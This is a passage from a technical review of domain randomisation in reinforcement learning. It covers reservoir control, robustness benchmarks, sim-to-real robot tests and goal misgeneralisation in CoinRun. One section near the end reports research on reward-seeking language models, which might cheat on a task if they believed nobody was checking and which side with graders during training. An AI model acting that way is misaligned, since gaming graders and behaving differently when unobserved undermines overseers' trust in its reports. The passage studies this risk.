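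The return is the net present value of production, with oil priced at $55 a barrel, a cost of $5 for each barrel of water injected or produced, and future income discounted by 10% a year. Nasir and Durlofsky trained the policy for 500 iterations, scored it on the 45 withheld representatives after every ten, and kept the version with the highest average score.

They compared this policy with a robust plan, a single schedule of well pressures optimised for the average net present value over the same 45 fields. The plan cannot react to measurements. The policy earned more on 44 of the 45 fields, and its average net present value was 14.7% ($64.3 million) higher. Its median regret was $3.8 million, compared with $60.7 million for the plan, and its largest regret was $61.7 million, compared with $161.2 million.

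Nasir and Durlofsky used the 45 fields as a validation set. Results on these fields determined which version of the policy they kept and helped them decide to stop at 500 iterations, before overfitting set in. Both choices favour the policy. But the plan had a more direct advantage, because the optimiser fitted it to the same fields, while the policy never trained on them. Choosing the best of 50 versions is unlikely to explain the policy's $64 million lead.

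A bigger concern is that the plan may have been a weak baseline. If the 14.7% is the ratio of the two averages, the plan averaged about $437 million on the 45 fields. The untrained policy, whose well settings were close to random, averaged $432 million on the training fields. Both averages weight each cluster equally, so they should be roughly comparable, and a properly optimised plan ought to beat random settings by more than 1%. Running constant mid-range pressures on the same 45 fields would show how much the optimisation had achieved.

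### A reference that the policy can beat

For the reference solutions, Nasir and Durlofsky gave the optimiser the true permeability of each field, started it from three different points and kept the best result. The policy still earned more than the reference solution on 47% of the fields. Its regret on those fields is negative, which means the optimiser missed a better solution.

The reference is therefore not an upper bound, and the true regret on every field is at least as large as the published regret. A simple remedy is to start one more optimisation from the policy's own settings. Its result will be at least as good as the policy's, although it may still fall short of the best possible.

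### Three fields that played no part in the choice

The three random fields give a cleaner check because Nasir and Durlofsky did not use them to train or choose the policy. They also applied the usual method of closed-loop reservoir management to these fields. At each decision, this method adjusts 30 models of the rock until they reproduce the measurements so far, then optimises the remaining settings over those models. The table shows the net present values in millions of dollars.

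| Field | Robust plan | Closed-loop management | Policy | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 335 | 454 | 465 | 463 |
| B | 392 | 559 | 598 | 612 |
| C | 463 | 540 | 551 | 554 |

The policy beat the plan by 39%, 53% and 19%, much more than it did on the 45 representatives. One likely reason is that the plan had been fitted to the representatives but not to these fields, though with only three fields the larger lead could also be chance. The lead averaged $141 million (95% confidence interval −$7 million to $290 million).

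Closed-loop management is the more informative comparison because, like the policy, it reacts to measurements. The policy outperforms it by an average of 3.8%, or $20 million, with an interval from −$20 million to $60 million. Nasir and Durlofsky ran closed-loop management three times for each field and kept the best result, so the policy's three wins are more impressive. Even so, the evidence that the policy is about as good as closed-loop management is stronger than the evidence that it is better.

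The policy's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer simulations. Training took 135,000, and the finished policy works for any field from the distribution, whereas closed-loop management took about 560,000 for a single reservoir. Nasir and Durlofsky note that gradient-based optimisers would reduce the 560,000 considerably. With enough processors, the two methods would also take about the same time, equivalent to 500 simulations in a row for the policy and 476 for closed-loop management.

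The published simulation count for the robust plan, 159,000, is based on 30 fields. The plan was actually optimised over 45 fields, which requires 238,500 simulations by the same formula.

### Five kinds of geology

The study's second example is harder because the style of the geology is also uncertain. Nasir and Durlofsky defined five scenarios with sand channels of different widths, thicknesses and orientations, and generated 500 three-dimensional fields for each. They grouped the 2,500 fields into 40 clusters, withheld one representative field from each, and trained on the rest using 240,000 simulations.

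On the representatives, the policy averaged 32.7% ($58.3 million) more than a robust plan. Its median regret was $6.7 million, compared with $63.9 million for the plan. The reference solution was better than the policy on only 26 of the 40 fields, so again it was not an upper bound.

These results have the same problems. The 40 fields were used both to choose the policy and to shape the plan, and this time there were no other fields for an independent check. The plan looks even weaker than in the first example: by the same arithmetic it averaged about $178 million, while the untrained policy averaged $218 million on the training fields. Either these averages are not comparable after all, or the optimiser found a poor plan. The low regret is better evidence for the policy because it does not depend on the plan.

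Nasir and Durlofsky left out closed-loop management here because matching measurements across several scenarios requires a more complicated procedure. The policy has a practical advantage in that its training method stays the same when the designer adds another kind of geology. But all five scenarios occur in training, so the example does not test the policy on an unfamiliar one. Training on four scenarios and testing on the fifth would do that with the same fields.

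### Later work on wells

In *Multi-Asset Closed-Loop Reservoir Management Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir and Durlofsky (2022) went on to train one policy for several reservoirs at once. This took about a third as much computation as training a separate policy for each reservoir and gave nearly identical results.

More recent work replaces the simulator with a faster learned model during training. In *Efficient Geothermal Well-Control Optimization via Diffusion-Surrogate Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a geothermal reservoir, where wells inject cold water and recover it after the hot rock heats it. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, predicts the next temperature and pressure maps from the current maps and the injection rates. The trained policy performed competitively with one trained directly on the simulator,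 and its training needed far fewer simulations.

This could greatly reduce the computation needed for domain randomisation, but Dai and colleagues solve an easier problem. Their policy receives the complete temperature and pressure maps, which no operator can measure, and they treat no rock property as uncertain. With many permeability fields, the learned model would also have to predict how each field responds, and its errors could be largest on unusual fields.

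In *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation*, Fotias and Gaganis (2026) treated the reservoir's permeability as unknown. Their policies control three wells that inject carbon dioxide and eight that remove salt water, with a decision every two years for 40 years. They trained the policies on a set of plausible reservoir models and tested them on one withheld from training.

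| Policy input | Simulator steps in training | Final test return |
|---|---|---|
| Current well data | 180,000 | 18.35 |
| Current and past well data | 90,000 | 19.62 |
| Current well data and maps of the whole reservoir | 180,000 | 19.60 |

The policy with past data scored 7% higher than the one with only current data, after half as much training. Dixit and ElSheikh, by contrast, found that current well data were enough. Their episodes had only five steps, and their fluid was incompressible, so the well pressures reflected the permeability immediately. Over 20 steps of carbon dioxide injection, quite different reservoirs can produce similar measurements, and past data help to tell them apart.

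However, Fotias and Gaganis ran only one test episode after each stage of training, always on the same reservoir, and did not repeat the training with other random seeds. The difference of 0.02 between the policy with past data and the one with full maps therefore does not show that either is better. Even the 7% advantage could be smaller or larger on another reservoir. By the zero-failure formula, success on one randomly drawn reservoir shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%.

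They also changed the reservoir after training and compared two ways of retraining the policy, each with 800 simulator steps (40 episodes). The direct method used only those steps. The other, tested in six variants, also trained the policy on a learned model of the reservoir.

| Change | Direct retraining | Learned model, best variant | Learned model, worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injector fails | 11.57 | 17.68 | 17.16 |
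| The reservoir leaks | −5.58 | 10.56 | −16.03 |
| Rock barriers divide the reservoir | 12.51 | 14.41 | 12.37 |

For the failed injector, every variant was far better than direct retraining. For the other two changes, the result depended on the variant, and the paper's main comparison uses the variant with the best final return in each case. An operator would have to choose a variant without knowing those returns, and in the leaking reservoir the wrong choice would have been much worse than direct retraining. The operator would also need to know what had gone wrong, because the 40 episodes take place in a simulator that already includes the fault.

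## What training and held-out scores have shown in benchmark studies

Each of the reservoir studies tested its own method on its own problem. Benchmark studies train several algorithms on the same tasks and score them on the same test conditions, which makes it easier to tell whether a high score comes from the method or from an easy problem.

### Default, random and extreme environments

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), an early benchmark of this kind, has three versions of each of six simulated tasks. The default version has fixed physics. In the random version, two or three physical quantities vary between episodes, each drawn uniformly from a range around its default value. In the extreme version, each of these quantities lies just below or just above its random range. Hopper's torso density, for example, is 1,000 by default,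 750 to 1,250 in the random version, and 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the extreme version.

Packer and colleagues trained policies on each version and tested them on all three, which gives nine pairings. They measured the percentage of episodes in which the policy reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres, and condensed five of the pairings into three scores:

| Trained on | Tested on default | Tested on random | Tested on extreme |
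|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default score | part of Extrapolation | part of Extrapolation |
| Random | not used | Interpolation score | part of Extrapolation |
| Extreme | not used | not used | not used |

The Extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, so rates of 50%, 20% and 80% give 43%, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Two of the three rates come from policies trained only on the default version, so the score measures fixed-setting policies more than randomised ones. The difference between the Default and Interpolation scores is not a generalisation gap, because the two scores come from different policies.

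The study compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and A2C, with two schemes designed to improve generalisation, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt trains on the worst episodes. RL² uses a recurrent network whose memory carries over between two episodes with the same parameter value. Each algorithm trained for the equivalent of 15,000 episodes. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks and five repetitions.

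| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | memoryless | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| A2C | recurrent | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| PPO | memoryless | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO | recurrent | 27% | 41% | 22% |
| EPOpt with A2C | memoryless | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with A2C | recurrent | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| EPOpt with PPO | memoryless | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| EPOpt with PPO | recurrent | 6% | 15% | 10% |
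| RL² with A2C | recurrent | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | recurrent | 22% | 30% | 21% |

In Packer and colleagues' table, the highest Default and Interpolation scores belong to a specialised scheme, EPOpt, combined with PPO and a memoryless network. Most of the other specialised combinations did badly even on the default version, so their low scores elsewhere reflect a failure to learn the task and are weak evidence of how well they generalise. The table therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Packer and colleagues drew, that ordinary algorithms generalise better than the specialised schemes.

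The update schedule may explain why EPOpt failed with A2C. This version of EPOpt collected 100 episodes before each update, so 15,000 episodes allowed only 150 updates. PPO takes many gradient steps per update, but A2C normally takes one, and 150 steps are very few for training a neural network. EPOpt began restricting training to the worst episodes only after the first 100 updates, so that restriction is unlikely to be the main cause.

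Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that policies trained on the default version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one. The drop in performance therefore partly results from this choice, and its size varied a lot between tasks. With a memoryless network, PPO's score on Hopper fell from 86% (Default) to 40% (Interpolation) and 10% (Extrapolation), while A2C still scored 94% on Extrapolation in CartPole, the pole-balancing task.

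### Choosing an algorithm by its training return

Zhao and colleagues asked whether the algorithm with the best training return is also the most robust. They trained seven variants of PPO on five tasks, with 12 runs of each, and tested them under four kinds of disturbance: noisy observations, noisy actions, physics that fluctuated within an episode, and changed physical parameters. Across the seven variants, training return correlated negatively with test score in 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance. They concluded that ranking algorithms by training return will often select the least robust one.

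With only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Three of the 20 correlations meet that threshold, but none of them involves changed physical parameters, where the correlations range from −0.63 to +0.32. The study therefore gives good reason not to trust training return as a guide to robustness, but only weak evidence that a high training return is a sign of poor robustness. It also mainly concerns policies trained in an unvaried simulator. Training return should be a better guide when each episode uses a new random value.

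Zhao and colleagues did try randomised training too. On Walker2d, they drew the physical parameters from a bell curve with a relative spread of 0.2 and obtained these test returns:

| Spread of the test parameters | Trained on default physics | Trained on randomised physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,725 ± 344 | 3,418 ± 549 |
| 0.2 | 3,229 ± 409 | 2,985 ± 486 |
| 0.4 | 2,462 ± 394 | 2,468 ± 342 |

Randomisation brought no visible benefit here, even on the distribution used for training, but it did help on average across all five tasks. In *Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Tasks and Domains*, a doctoral thesis that continues this work, Zhao (2020) suggests that one reason randomisation can disappoint is that combining updates from different environments can make learning unstable. Zhao proposes finding an improved policy for each environment separately, then moving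 the shared policy towards all of them. This raised both the training reward and the robustness of the policies.

### Average and worst case on the same grid

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite of Zouitine and colleagues partly answers whether Packer's finding held up. It varies three parameters per robot, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass, and tests on an even grid over the same ranges as training. Overall, domain randomisation had the highest average return, and M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return. On the scale used here, a policy trained without randomisation scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

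| Robot | Domain randomisation, worst case | Domain randomisation, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1.65 ± 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 2.31 ± 0.27 |
| Hopper | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 2.08 ± 0.49 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 1.15 ± 2.47 |
| Walker | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 1.22 ± 0.34 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten training runs, domain randomisation clearly leads on average return for Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and M2TD3 clearly leads in the worst case only for Ant. About 40% of M2TD3's overall worst-case lead comes from HumanoidStandup, where the scores are too noisy to rank the methods.

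Two other methods that train against an adversary, RARL and NR-MDP, had lower average returns than the policy trained without randomisation. An ordinary algorithm trained on varied parameters had a higher average return than all three specialised methods, which is consistent with Packer and colleagues' conclusion. That conclusion does not hold for the worst case, which they did not measure.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate unfavourable training episodes, and reports higher returns than both domain randomisation and M2TD3 in most environments with altered physics. The method's inventors ran this comparison themselves, and they had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms using *Robust Gymnasium*, an independent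 benchmark of more than sixty tasks.

### A larger benchmark from 2026

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 algorithms under 220 altered conditions, with five training runs each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 is that of a strong reference policy. The robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the largest.

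The standard methods trained only on the default environment, and domain randomisation counted as a robust method, so this comparison differs from Packer's. The robust methods' lead shows that preparing for variation helps, but not that specialised methods beat plain randomisation. How the lead narrows also depends on the training ranges. On the three walking and running robots, the domain randomisation policies trained on changes of up to 10% and were tested on changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 10% test was at the edge of the training range, and the others were outside it. Training on changes of up to 40% might have preserved more of the lead, or reduced performance near the default.

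The benchmark also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Some of its methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data and use a generative model to generate possible outcomes. They beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but beat the ordinary algorithm they were built on by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Most of the apparent gain came from starting with a good algorithm. Methods that vary the physics or apply disturbing forces during training gained more on this stricter comparison, at 6.6 points (3.8 to 9.6).

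Training budgets differed as well. Algorithms based on soft actor-critic ran for one million steps, most of those based on PPO ran for two million, and two that train against corrupted observations ran for about five million, as in their original publication. One of those two was the strongest method that learns by interacting with the simulator, and some of its lead may come from the extra training.

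### Randomised metabolism

*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Dynamic Metabolic Control* (Espinel-Ríos, Walser and Zhang, 2025) used domain randomisation to train policies for simulated *E. coli* bacteria that make fatty acids. Every hour for 25 hours, the policy sets the dose of a signal that makes the cells produce a key enzyme. Too little enzyme slows production and too much is toxic. Each episode randomised the starting conditions and two reaction rates that govern how fast the cells make the enzyme and the protein that represses it. The baseline was a constant dose that an earlier study had found to be best. The table shows the final fatty acid concentration in grams per litre.

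| Uncertainty | Constant dose | Learned policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.61 | 2.27 | 41% |
| 10% | 1.57 | 2.18 | 39% |
| 15% | 1.54 | 2.07 | 35% |
| 20% | 1.46 | 2.00 | 37% |
| 25% | 1.38 | 1.93 | 40% |

Espinel-Ríos and colleagues kept the policy from the training round with the highest average score over 500 episodes. If the published scores come from those same episodes, this selection would inflate them only slightly. At 25% uncertainty, the average has a standard error of 0.02, so picking the best of 350 equally good rounds would raise it by about 0.06, which is small compared with the policy's lead of 0.55.

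The table doesn't show whether randomisation helped, because there is only one policy for each level of uncertainty, trained and scored at that level. Testing this would require scoring the policy trained at 0% uncertainty at 25%, which would take only 500 more simulated batches. Between 0% and 25% uncertainty, the learned policies lost 15% of their output and the constant dose lost 14%, so the learned policies were no more robust in relative terms. Their advantage seems to come from adjusting the dose over time.

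In a second process, which makes lactate, the policy's lead over a constant signal shrank from 28% without uncertainty to 13% at the highest level of uncertainty. The policy was rewarded for following a preset enzyme profile, not for producing lactate, so good training returns did not guarantee a high yield. The tests for both processes used only values from the training distribution, and Espinel-Ríos and colleagues leave the systematic study of overfitting to later work.

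### Why the studies disagree

Results differ most on HalfCheetah, where domain randomisation failed in Vinitsky's first experiment but had the best average return of any method in Zouitine's benchmark. The friction ranges probably explain much of this difference. Vinitsky's range stopped at 0.9 times the default, so the ground was always more slippery than normal. Zouitine's range ran from 0.1 to 4.0 with a default of 0.4, so more than 90% of it was above the default. This explanation fits the reversal that Vinitsky and colleagues saw when they raised their range.

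Differences in task and base algorithm explain most of the conflict between results for EPOpt. Its inventors reported gains on simulated robots, and Packer and colleagues also found gains on Hopper and HalfCheetah when they combined it with PPO. The poor results came from tasks with a few discrete actions, from A2C and from recurrent networks.

Studies also differ on whether randomisation lowers performance in the default environment. *Evaluating Domain Randomization in Deep Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) reused Packer's three versions but varied only the friction of the ground, with two algorithms on six robots. On default friction, policies trained on the default version were best in five of the 12 cases, those trained on the random version in five, and those trained on the extreme version in two. If the training version made no difference, each would be best in about four,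 so the results give no sign that randomisation lowers performance. Boitel and Zhang's randomised heating controller did 8.7% worse in the expected zone, but its designers had randomised 25 parameters. Performance is more likely to suffer when the physics varies widely, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns.

Variation between random seeds explains some of the rest. On Walker2d, Zhao's randomised policies scored 307 points lower in the default environment. If the published spreads measure variation between training runs, that difference has a standard error of about 190 and could easily be due to chance.

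### How to read a pattern of scores

Even after measuring both scores in the same way, the designer needs a baseline to judge whether they are high or low, such as the reference solutions or the returns of policies trained separately on a few of the parameter values.

| Training | Held-out | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The policy is robust, or the test is easy | Score a fixed-setting policy on the same test |
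| High | Low | Too few training values, or test values outside the range | Score fresh draws from the training distribution |
| Low | Low | Failed training, impossible values, or a hidden parameter the policy needs to know | Train separate policies on a few single values |
| Lower | Higher | Different measurement, an easier test set, or chance | Rescore both sets identically and compare regret |

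When training and held-out scores are both high, the designer can compare them with the score of a policy trained at a fixed setting. If that policy also scores well, the parameters hardly matter within this range and the test provides little evidence about randomisation. If it fails, the randomised policy has learned something useful, and the designer can move on to values beyond the range. Measures other than return are also worth checking at this stage. In one of Chen's tests, a robot arm trained with domain randomisation opened a drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the permitted strain on its joints in every episode. A method that also penalised strain opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

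Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes on its 16 training values and 50% on the test set. If it also succeeds in about 50% on fresh draws from the training distribution, it has overfitted to the 16 values and needs more of them, as CoinRun's agents needed more levels. If it succeeds in 88% on the fresh draws, 16 values are enough, and the low test score comes from how the test values differ from the training distribution. Training a separate policy on some of the failed values then shows whether a higher success rate is possible there. If it is, the designer can widen the training range or limit the claim to the range where the policy works.

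Training and held-out scores were both low for most specialised combinations in Packer's benchmark, and more training values would not have helped them. If separate policies, each trained on a single value, also fail, the fault lies in the algorithm, its settings or the values themselves. If they succeed, the designer can give the randomised policy the parameter value as an input. A large improvement means that the policy lacked information, so a memory or an early test action may help. If nothing changes, the problem is probably learning many environments at once, and the designer can try longer training or ranges that start narrow and widen gradually.

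Held-out scores can be higher than training scores. In Zhao's Walker2d results, the randomised policies averaged 2,445 in training and 2,985 in the test with the same spread of parameters. The scores of policies trained on default physics rose similarly, from 3,129 to 3,725, although their physics did not change. The increase therefore probably comes from how the scores were measured, as in the quadrotor experiment.

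If held-out scores are still higher than training scores when both are scored identically, the test set may be easier. Suppose a policy averages 540 on the training values and 660 on the held-out ones, while the reference solutions average 600 and 750. The generalisation gap of −120 looks excellent, but regret rises from 60 on the training values to 90 on the held-out ones, so the policy falls further short of what is possible on values it has not seen.

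## What a high held-out score leaves untested

Training and held-out values usually come from the same simulator and the same uncertainty distribution, so the two scores share any errors in either. Let $J_p$ be a policy's average simulated return under the designer's distribution $p$, $J_q$ its average simulated return under the true distribution $q$, and $J_{\text{real}}$ its average return on the real systems. Then

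$$J_p-J_{\text{real}}=\underbrace{(J_p-J_q)}_{\text{wrong distribution}}+\underbrace{(J_q-J_{\text{real}})}_{\text{wrong simulator}}.$$

Testing more values makes the estimate of $J_p$ more precise but changes neither of the two errors.

### Errors that both sets share

Suppose a walking robot falls whenever friction is below 0.45. The designer expects friction to be uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 1.0, so the robot falls on about 8% of the held-out values. If friction on real floors is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.9, it falls on 25% of them. Success rates under two distributions can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, one sixth of the probability moves from the top of the range to the bottom, and the failure rate rises by the full sixth. A designer who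 thinks a tenth of the probability may be misplaced should therefore allow for a success rate ten percentage points lower. Inferring the distribution from measurements reduces this error, but only if the simulator can reproduce the measurements.

The simulator may also leave out physics that matters. Dixit and ElSheikh's first reservoir model treats water and oil as a single fluid in both the training and held-out fields. The held-out scores therefore cannot show how the policy would perform where the two fluids flow differently, even with more test fields.

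Domain randomisation normally keeps parameters fixed within an episode, but they can change during real use. A delivery robot, for example, gets heavier when it picks up a parcel. Held-out episodes in which the robot is either empty or loaded throughout don't test how the policy handles the change. Policies with memory are probably the most likely to have trouble, because in training they could estimate the parameters in the first few steps and rely on that estimate until the end. The designer can usually test this in the same simulator by changing the mass halfway through an episode.

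Finally, both sets can miss the same rare values. A condition that occurs in 1% of samples has a 72% chance of being absent from both a random training set of 16 values and a random test set of 16. A test of 300 values would include it about three times, but failing every time would lower the success rate by only about one percentage point. A designer who can name the condition learns far more by testing it separately.

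### Simulated and real success on a robot arm

In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) measured how well simulated success predicted real success. They trained policies in simulation by ten methods and ran them on a real robot arm. The three tasks were reaching a point above a table, pushing a block to a target, and tilting a plate to slide an object to a target. The simulated tests used the same randomisation as training. One of the methods, random force injection, keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and applies small random forces at every time step. The results table shows success rates for six of the ten methods.

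| Training | Memory | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | no | 100% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| No randomisation | yes | 100% | 0% | 67% | 10% |
| Domain randomisation | no | 99% | 62% | 55% | 33% |
| Domain randomisation | yes | 99% | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| Random forces | no | 100% | 86% | 100% | 81% |
| Random forces | yes | 100% | 10% | 33% | 38% |

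In simulated reaching, nine of the ten methods succeeded at least 97% of the time, but their real success rates ranged from 0% to 86%. In pushing, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.32 across the nine methods that ran on the arm, and −0.39 when the best method was excluded. The results were even worse in sliding, where the memoryless policy trained without randomisation always succeeded in simulation but dropped the object in every real attempt.

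The rankings are an imperfect test of how well simulated scores predict real ones, because each method was scored under its own simulated conditions, which were easier for a policy trained without randomisation than for a randomised one. Scoring all the policies on one common set of randomised environments might have predicted the real order better. The drop from 99% to 62% or 14% does not depend on this comparison, and it is too large to be due to chance, even with only 21 real attempts per method. The real figures for domain randomisation may be too high, since Valassakis and colleagues allowed themselves to adjust the ranges up to twice after seeing how the arm performed.

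Memory made little difference to reaching in simulation but greatly reduced success on the real arm. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the episodes were too short for the policy to learn much about the dynamics, or that the networks needed more tuning. Short episodes would explain why memory did not help, but not why it reduced real success. The policies may have learned to use patterns in the simulator's responses that the real arm does not produce. However, memory improved real performance in Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing experiment.

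Applying random forces to the simulated arm did at least as well as domain randomisation overall, and took a few hours to tune instead of several days. The forces may work well because they push the arm into states that physics missing from the simulator would also cause, so the designer does not have to know what is missing.

### A powertrain on a test bench

Simulated scores were more useful in a newer experiment. When a car's motor torque changes suddenly, the shafts and gears vibrate. Backlash (play between the gears) makes this worse because the parts separate and then collide. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) tested a conventional controller, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a combination in which the policy corrects the conventional controller. The simulated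 tests varied six physical quantities by up to 50% in either direction. The controllers then ran on a test bench without further training. The table shows the tracking error, where lower is better.

| Controller | Simulated, random settings | Simulated, extreme settings | Bench, normal backlash | Bench, 50% more backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 3.60 | 0.74 | 1.12 |
| Conventional | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
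| Policy alone | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Combination | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The ranking from each simulated test differed from the bench ranking in only one of the six pairwise comparisons. On random settings, the conventional controller beat the combination by 0.05. That is about the standard error of the conventional controller's average over 100 settings, so the order could be due to chance.

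The error on the extreme settings matters more. There the policy alone had 12% less error than the conventional controller, but on the bench it had about 50% more. On the random settings it had 47% more, close to the bench result. The bench differed from the default model mainly in its backlash and damping, so it was probably more like a typical random setting than an extreme one.

The simulated tests also overestimated the variation between training runs. On the default model, the standard deviation across five runs of the policy alone was 18% of its average error, compared with about 0.5% on the bench. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect that the real actuator has friction that the simulator lacks, which would explain a steady error in the policy's response. Such friction could also have masked the differences between the five policies. With only four controllers and one bench, the experiment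 supports using simulated tests to rank controllers roughly, but not to predict their exact performance.

### Learning the wrong goal

The failures so far have come from physics that the policy could not handle, but a policy can also keep its skills and use them for the wrong purpose. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin, which normally lies at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

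The success rate alone can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that proposes a remedy, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. With the coin placed at random, the trained agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because an agent that keeps running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

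An ordinary held-out set cannot distinguish "go to the coin" from "go to the right" if the coin is in the same position in every training and held-out level. The two policies in effect act identically when the coin is in that position, so they earn the same return on every level in both sets, even if they act differently when it is elsewhere. Adding more levels of the same kind cannot separate them.

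Nasir and Durlofsky priced oil at $55 a barrel in all their training and held-out fields. Their policy may have learned to operate wells in ways that are profitable only near that price, and no score on those fields would reveal it. A designer can look for such cases by listing everything that is the same in both sets and asking which of these the policy might rely on.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and that more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

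But the amount of randomisation needed depends on the task. In another of Langosco's experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a larger region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In a third experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually chose the gem. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape, which the training reward did not specify.

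Monitoring the value network's predictions would not have revealed the failure in CoinRun either. Predicted reward was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it, so it would have risen as the agent ran past the coin.

### When variety favours a general strategy

Varied training removes coincidences such as the coin always being at the end of the level. It may also make other unintended strategies more likely, at least in language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward itself.

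*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by unintended means. For example, a reward-seeking model may notice that it could cheat on a programming task, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and solve the task properly. It then behaves as the designer wanted, but might behave differently if it believed that nobody was checking.

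Varying the training environments could favour any strategy that works in all of them, including an unintended one. Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in all 10,000. If the episodes are split evenly across 100 environments, such a trick can earn reward in only 100 episodes, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn it in all 10,000. The intended strategy can benefit in the same way if it is equally general, so variety alone does not determine which general strategy the agent learns.

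Two related works support parts of this argument. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently varied training even if it was very rare at first. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small artificial policy on a reward defined without reference to a particular trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with reward and less common when the correlation was negative. It could not spread if none of the policy's possible actions displayed it.

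The evidence from larger models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning progressed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The replication compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it did not test whether more varied training changes this behaviour.

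Reward-seeking in Meinke's sense is hardly a concern for the small control policies in most domain randomisation studies, because a network that balances a pole has no representation of a grader. For a language model, a held-out score has the same limitation as in CoinRun. Every training and held-out task has a grader, so the score cannot distinguish a model whose goal is to do the task from one whose goal is to satisfy the grader.

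### Second simulators and extreme settings

Testing in a second simulator can reveal that a policy relies on peculiarities of the first. For instance, simulators differ in how they compute contact between objects, and a policy that works with only one of these methods is unlikely to work on hardware. However, both simulators may omit the same friction or delay.

A method can also succeed in simulated transfer tests and still fail in the real world. One method in Valassakis's comparison first tries a few actions and uses the responses to summarise the dynamics for the main policy. Earlier work had tested its transfer only from one simulation to another. In the comparison, it succeeded in 97% of simulated reaching episodes and 5% of real ones.

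Testing at extreme settings can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. For the powertrain, Yonezawa and colleagues tested all 256 combinations of the minimum and maximum values of eight quantities: the six physical ones and two levels of the signal that the controller had to follow. This exposed a serious weakness in the conventional controller, whose average error rose from 0.65 on random settings to 1.67 on these. But the number of combinations doubles with every additional quantity, so the 67 randomised parameters in the robot arm's pushing task would give about $1.5\times10^{20}$ combinations. Extreme tests can also miss failures in the middle of the range, and they cannot cover physics that the simulator lacks.

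### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Another approach is to check whether the real system resembles anything in training. Danesh and colleagues do this with several value networks. They train the networks to predict reward accurately in familiar environments, and add a penalty that drives their predictions apart on data from environments with altered physics. Strong disagreement between the networks then suggests unfamiliar conditions. The procedure is:

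1. Train the policy and the value networks on a narrow range of one parameter, using data from a slightly wider range for the penalty.
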